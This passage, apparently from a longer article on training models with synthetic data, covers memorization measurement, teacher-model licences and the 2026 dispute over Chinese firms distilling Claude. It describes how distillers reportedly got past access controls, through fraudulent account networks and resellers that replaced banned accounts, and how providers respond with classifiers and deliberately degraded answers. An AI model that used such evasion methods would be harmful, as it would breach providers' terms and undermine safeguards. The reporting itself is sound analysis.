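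The amount of copying they found depended on how they measured it. When they compared 100,000 outputs with the training examples character by character, almost none reached a similarity of 0.9, a common threshold for approximate memorization. They then compared meanings, using embeddings and a stricter threshold of 0.95, and conservatively estimated that character matching had missed at least nine-tenths of the memorized data.

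One output was a multiple-choice question on the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. A training example had the same question and the same correct answer, 5184, but mostly different wrong options. The pair's similarity was 0.70 by character matching and 0.99 by meaning. Both worked solutions printed exponents as ordinary digits, so 6⁴ appeared as "64". A model that had only learned how to write such questions would be unlikely to reproduce this formatting fault.

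Barbero and colleagues also trained a base model on data extracted in this way and recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. They conclude that distillation can indirectly train a student on the teacher's dataset. The student's developers may therefore be using text whose licence they have never seen, and an open licence on the teacher's weights doesn't necessarily cover that text.

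The embedding measure suits the researchers' purpose of finding out whether a competitor could recover valuable data, but it is less suitable for estimating legal risk. Copyright protects the wording of a mathematics question, not the idea, so a question with the same meaning in different words may not infringe. For privacy, reproducing a single phone number exactly matters more than any similarity of meaning.

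The method doesn't directly apply to closed models, because their users don't normally control the template. If an open model's training data is secret, outsiders can't repeat the comparison with that data, but a developer can still search the generated questions for personal details and for long passages that appear elsewhere on the web. With a fully open teacher such as Olmo 3, a developer can compare the questions with the training data directly and remove close matches.

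### Which teachers permit training on their output

As of late 2026, whether developers may train on a model's output depends mainly on whether they use a hosted model or download one. According to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic also restricts training competing systems without its permission.

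The licences of downloadable models are usually more generous, though their conditions vary.

| Teacher | Terms | Training another model on its output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's hosted models | OpenAI's terms | Restricted for competing models, with exceptions |
| Claude | Anthropic's terms | Restricted for competing models without permission |
| gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B, Olmo 3 7B | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
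| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Allowed, with distillation mentioned explicitly |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 Community License | Allowed, but a student released to others needs a name that begins with "Llama" |
| Gemma 3 | Google's Gemma terms | Allowed, but a student trained to perform like Gemma inherits Gemma's use restrictions |

Terms can differ between models from the same company, and between versions of the same model. OpenAI restricts training on ChatGPT's answers but allows training on those of gpt-oss-20b, which it released under Apache 2.0. Llama 3's licence barred developers from using the model's output to improve any language model outside the Llama 3 family. Meta dropped this ban from the licence for Llama 3.1, released three months later. A Magpie dataset made with Llama 3 can therefore have stricter terms than one made the same way with Llama 3.1. Developers should save a copy of the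 terms on the day they generate the data, because providers change them.

These terms can cover rankings as well as answers. Anthropic complained that DeepSeek, among other things, had Claude grade text against a scoring guide, using it as a reward model. The rankings in SDF were likewise ChatGPT's output, even though Baize wrote the answers. Using a hosted model only to evaluate a finished student seems safer, since the student isn't trained on the judge's output, but a ban on "developing" competitors could cover this if read strictly. To avoid the question, a developer can use an Apache-licensed judge for training and keep hosted models for a final comparison that their terms allow.

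The simplest course for a project like Baize is to take both the base model and the teacher from the Apache-licensed group and use seeds that the team wrote or that have a clear open licence. This option didn't exist in 2023, because the only teachers good enough were behind an API. A project can now avoid most of the restrictions that Baize inherited from Meta and OpenAI if it accepts a somewhat weaker teacher.

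### The dispute over distillation

The restrictions on hosted models became an international issue in 2026. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's output for training. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax (about four-fifths of the total), over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek (about 1%).

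Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, resellers spread requests over large networks of accounts and replace each account it bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

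These details make the accusation more credible than the totals alone would. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. The resellers also mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers, which makes an exact count difficult.

None of the three companies appears to have publicly answered the February accusation. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the later American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). By contrast, Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred the Chinese company's researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result.

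Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models. It objects to competitors using deception to take capabilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop. It argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also argues that distillation lets Chinese companies get around US limits on chip exports, making their progress look like proof that the limits don't work.

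The safety argument is plausible, but it depends on what data the distillers collect. Baize learned some refusals by imitating ChatGPT, so a student model can copy safe behaviour. A company that collects mainly programming and tool-use data, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, would get few examples of refusals and would have to add its own safety training.

Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* argues that learning from Claude's or GPT's answers may not infringe copyright, and points out that the companies accused of distillation are accused of asking questions, not of hacking or stealing code. If the answers have no human author, there may be no copyright to infringe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give customers whatever rights the company has in the output. This helps ordinary customers, who want to own the output, but makes it harder for the provider to claim copyright later.

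A second argument concerns consistency. Willems (2025), in *The Fair Use Paradox*, argues that the defences AI companies use for training on copyrighted works apply equally to a student trained on another model's output. These defences are that the result is transformative, that it rarely repeats its sources word for word, and that it learns as a person does. Anthropic has benefited from such reasoning. According to the legal publisher Chambers, Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, and compared Claude to a person who learns from what they read. He left Anthropic's use of pirated copies for trial, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Jenkins (2026) also makes the consistency argument in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*.

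The charge of inconsistency works well against a copyright claim but less well against a contract claim. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but it doesn't excuse a customer who trains a competitor after promising not to. Most authors of the books in a training set never had such an agreement with an AI company, though some website owners say they did. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had collected users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, which is similar to Anthropic's complaint about the Chinese companies.

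The strongest legal claims against the distillers therefore concern how they got access. Variant separates claims for breach of contract from those based on torts and other statutes. It considers access unauthorized when the provider has explicitly banned the user or revoked access, and gives the Chinese laboratories as its example. A trade-secret claim might work for reasoning that a provider deliberately hides, but probably not for answers that it sells to any customer.

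Terms of use are harder to apply to third parties. Variant describes a service that resells access to Claude and records the exchanges, and a user who sells their own conversations to a laboratory through a browser plugin. A laboratory that buys such records may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. The Falcon team was in a similar position when it trained on ChatGPT text that Xu and colleagues had collected.

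Sources also disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models, and neither side gave a measurement. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some researchers distil proprietary models openly. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. They warned in the same paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. The project is much closer in scale and method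 to Baize than to the campaigns Anthropic describes.

### What governments have done

Governments have mostly made threats and accusations so far. In July 2026, US officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment. The US also raised the possibility of sanctions that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

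In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), jointly warned about large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Like Anthropic, the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they accuse the companies of breaching terms of use and evading regional restrictions.

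Parts of this document should be read with caution. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1's release. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, whose licence allows anyone to train on its output. These errors don't disprove the wider accusation, but they show that the agencies did not carefully separate permitted uses from forbidden ones.

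The same month, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic publicly attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total in its February accusation.

The law has changed little. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) reported in mid-October that the US had not put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations, and had no comprehensive policy on distillation. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, arguing that it would give the US time to develop its models safely. But she defines distillation as something companies do with false accounts, which leaves out the legitimate uses that even Anthropic and the US agencies recognize. A law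 with a definition that broad could affect ordinary research.

Providers' technical defences have developed faster, and they can affect researchers who have broken no rules. Zhou reports that Anthropic now limits users' ability to edit conversation histories, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Editing histories is also a normal step in making synthetic dialogues. Xu and colleagues, for example, replaced ChatGPT's short replies with longer ones. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's early estimate that its safeguards leave distillers with 90% to 99% less data, while its classifiers may block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

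The US agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A researcher whose permitted project triggered this defence by mistake could collect thousands of slightly degraded answers without any warning, whereas a blocked request would be visible. This is another reason to prefer a downloaded teacher model, whose weights stay the same throughout a project.
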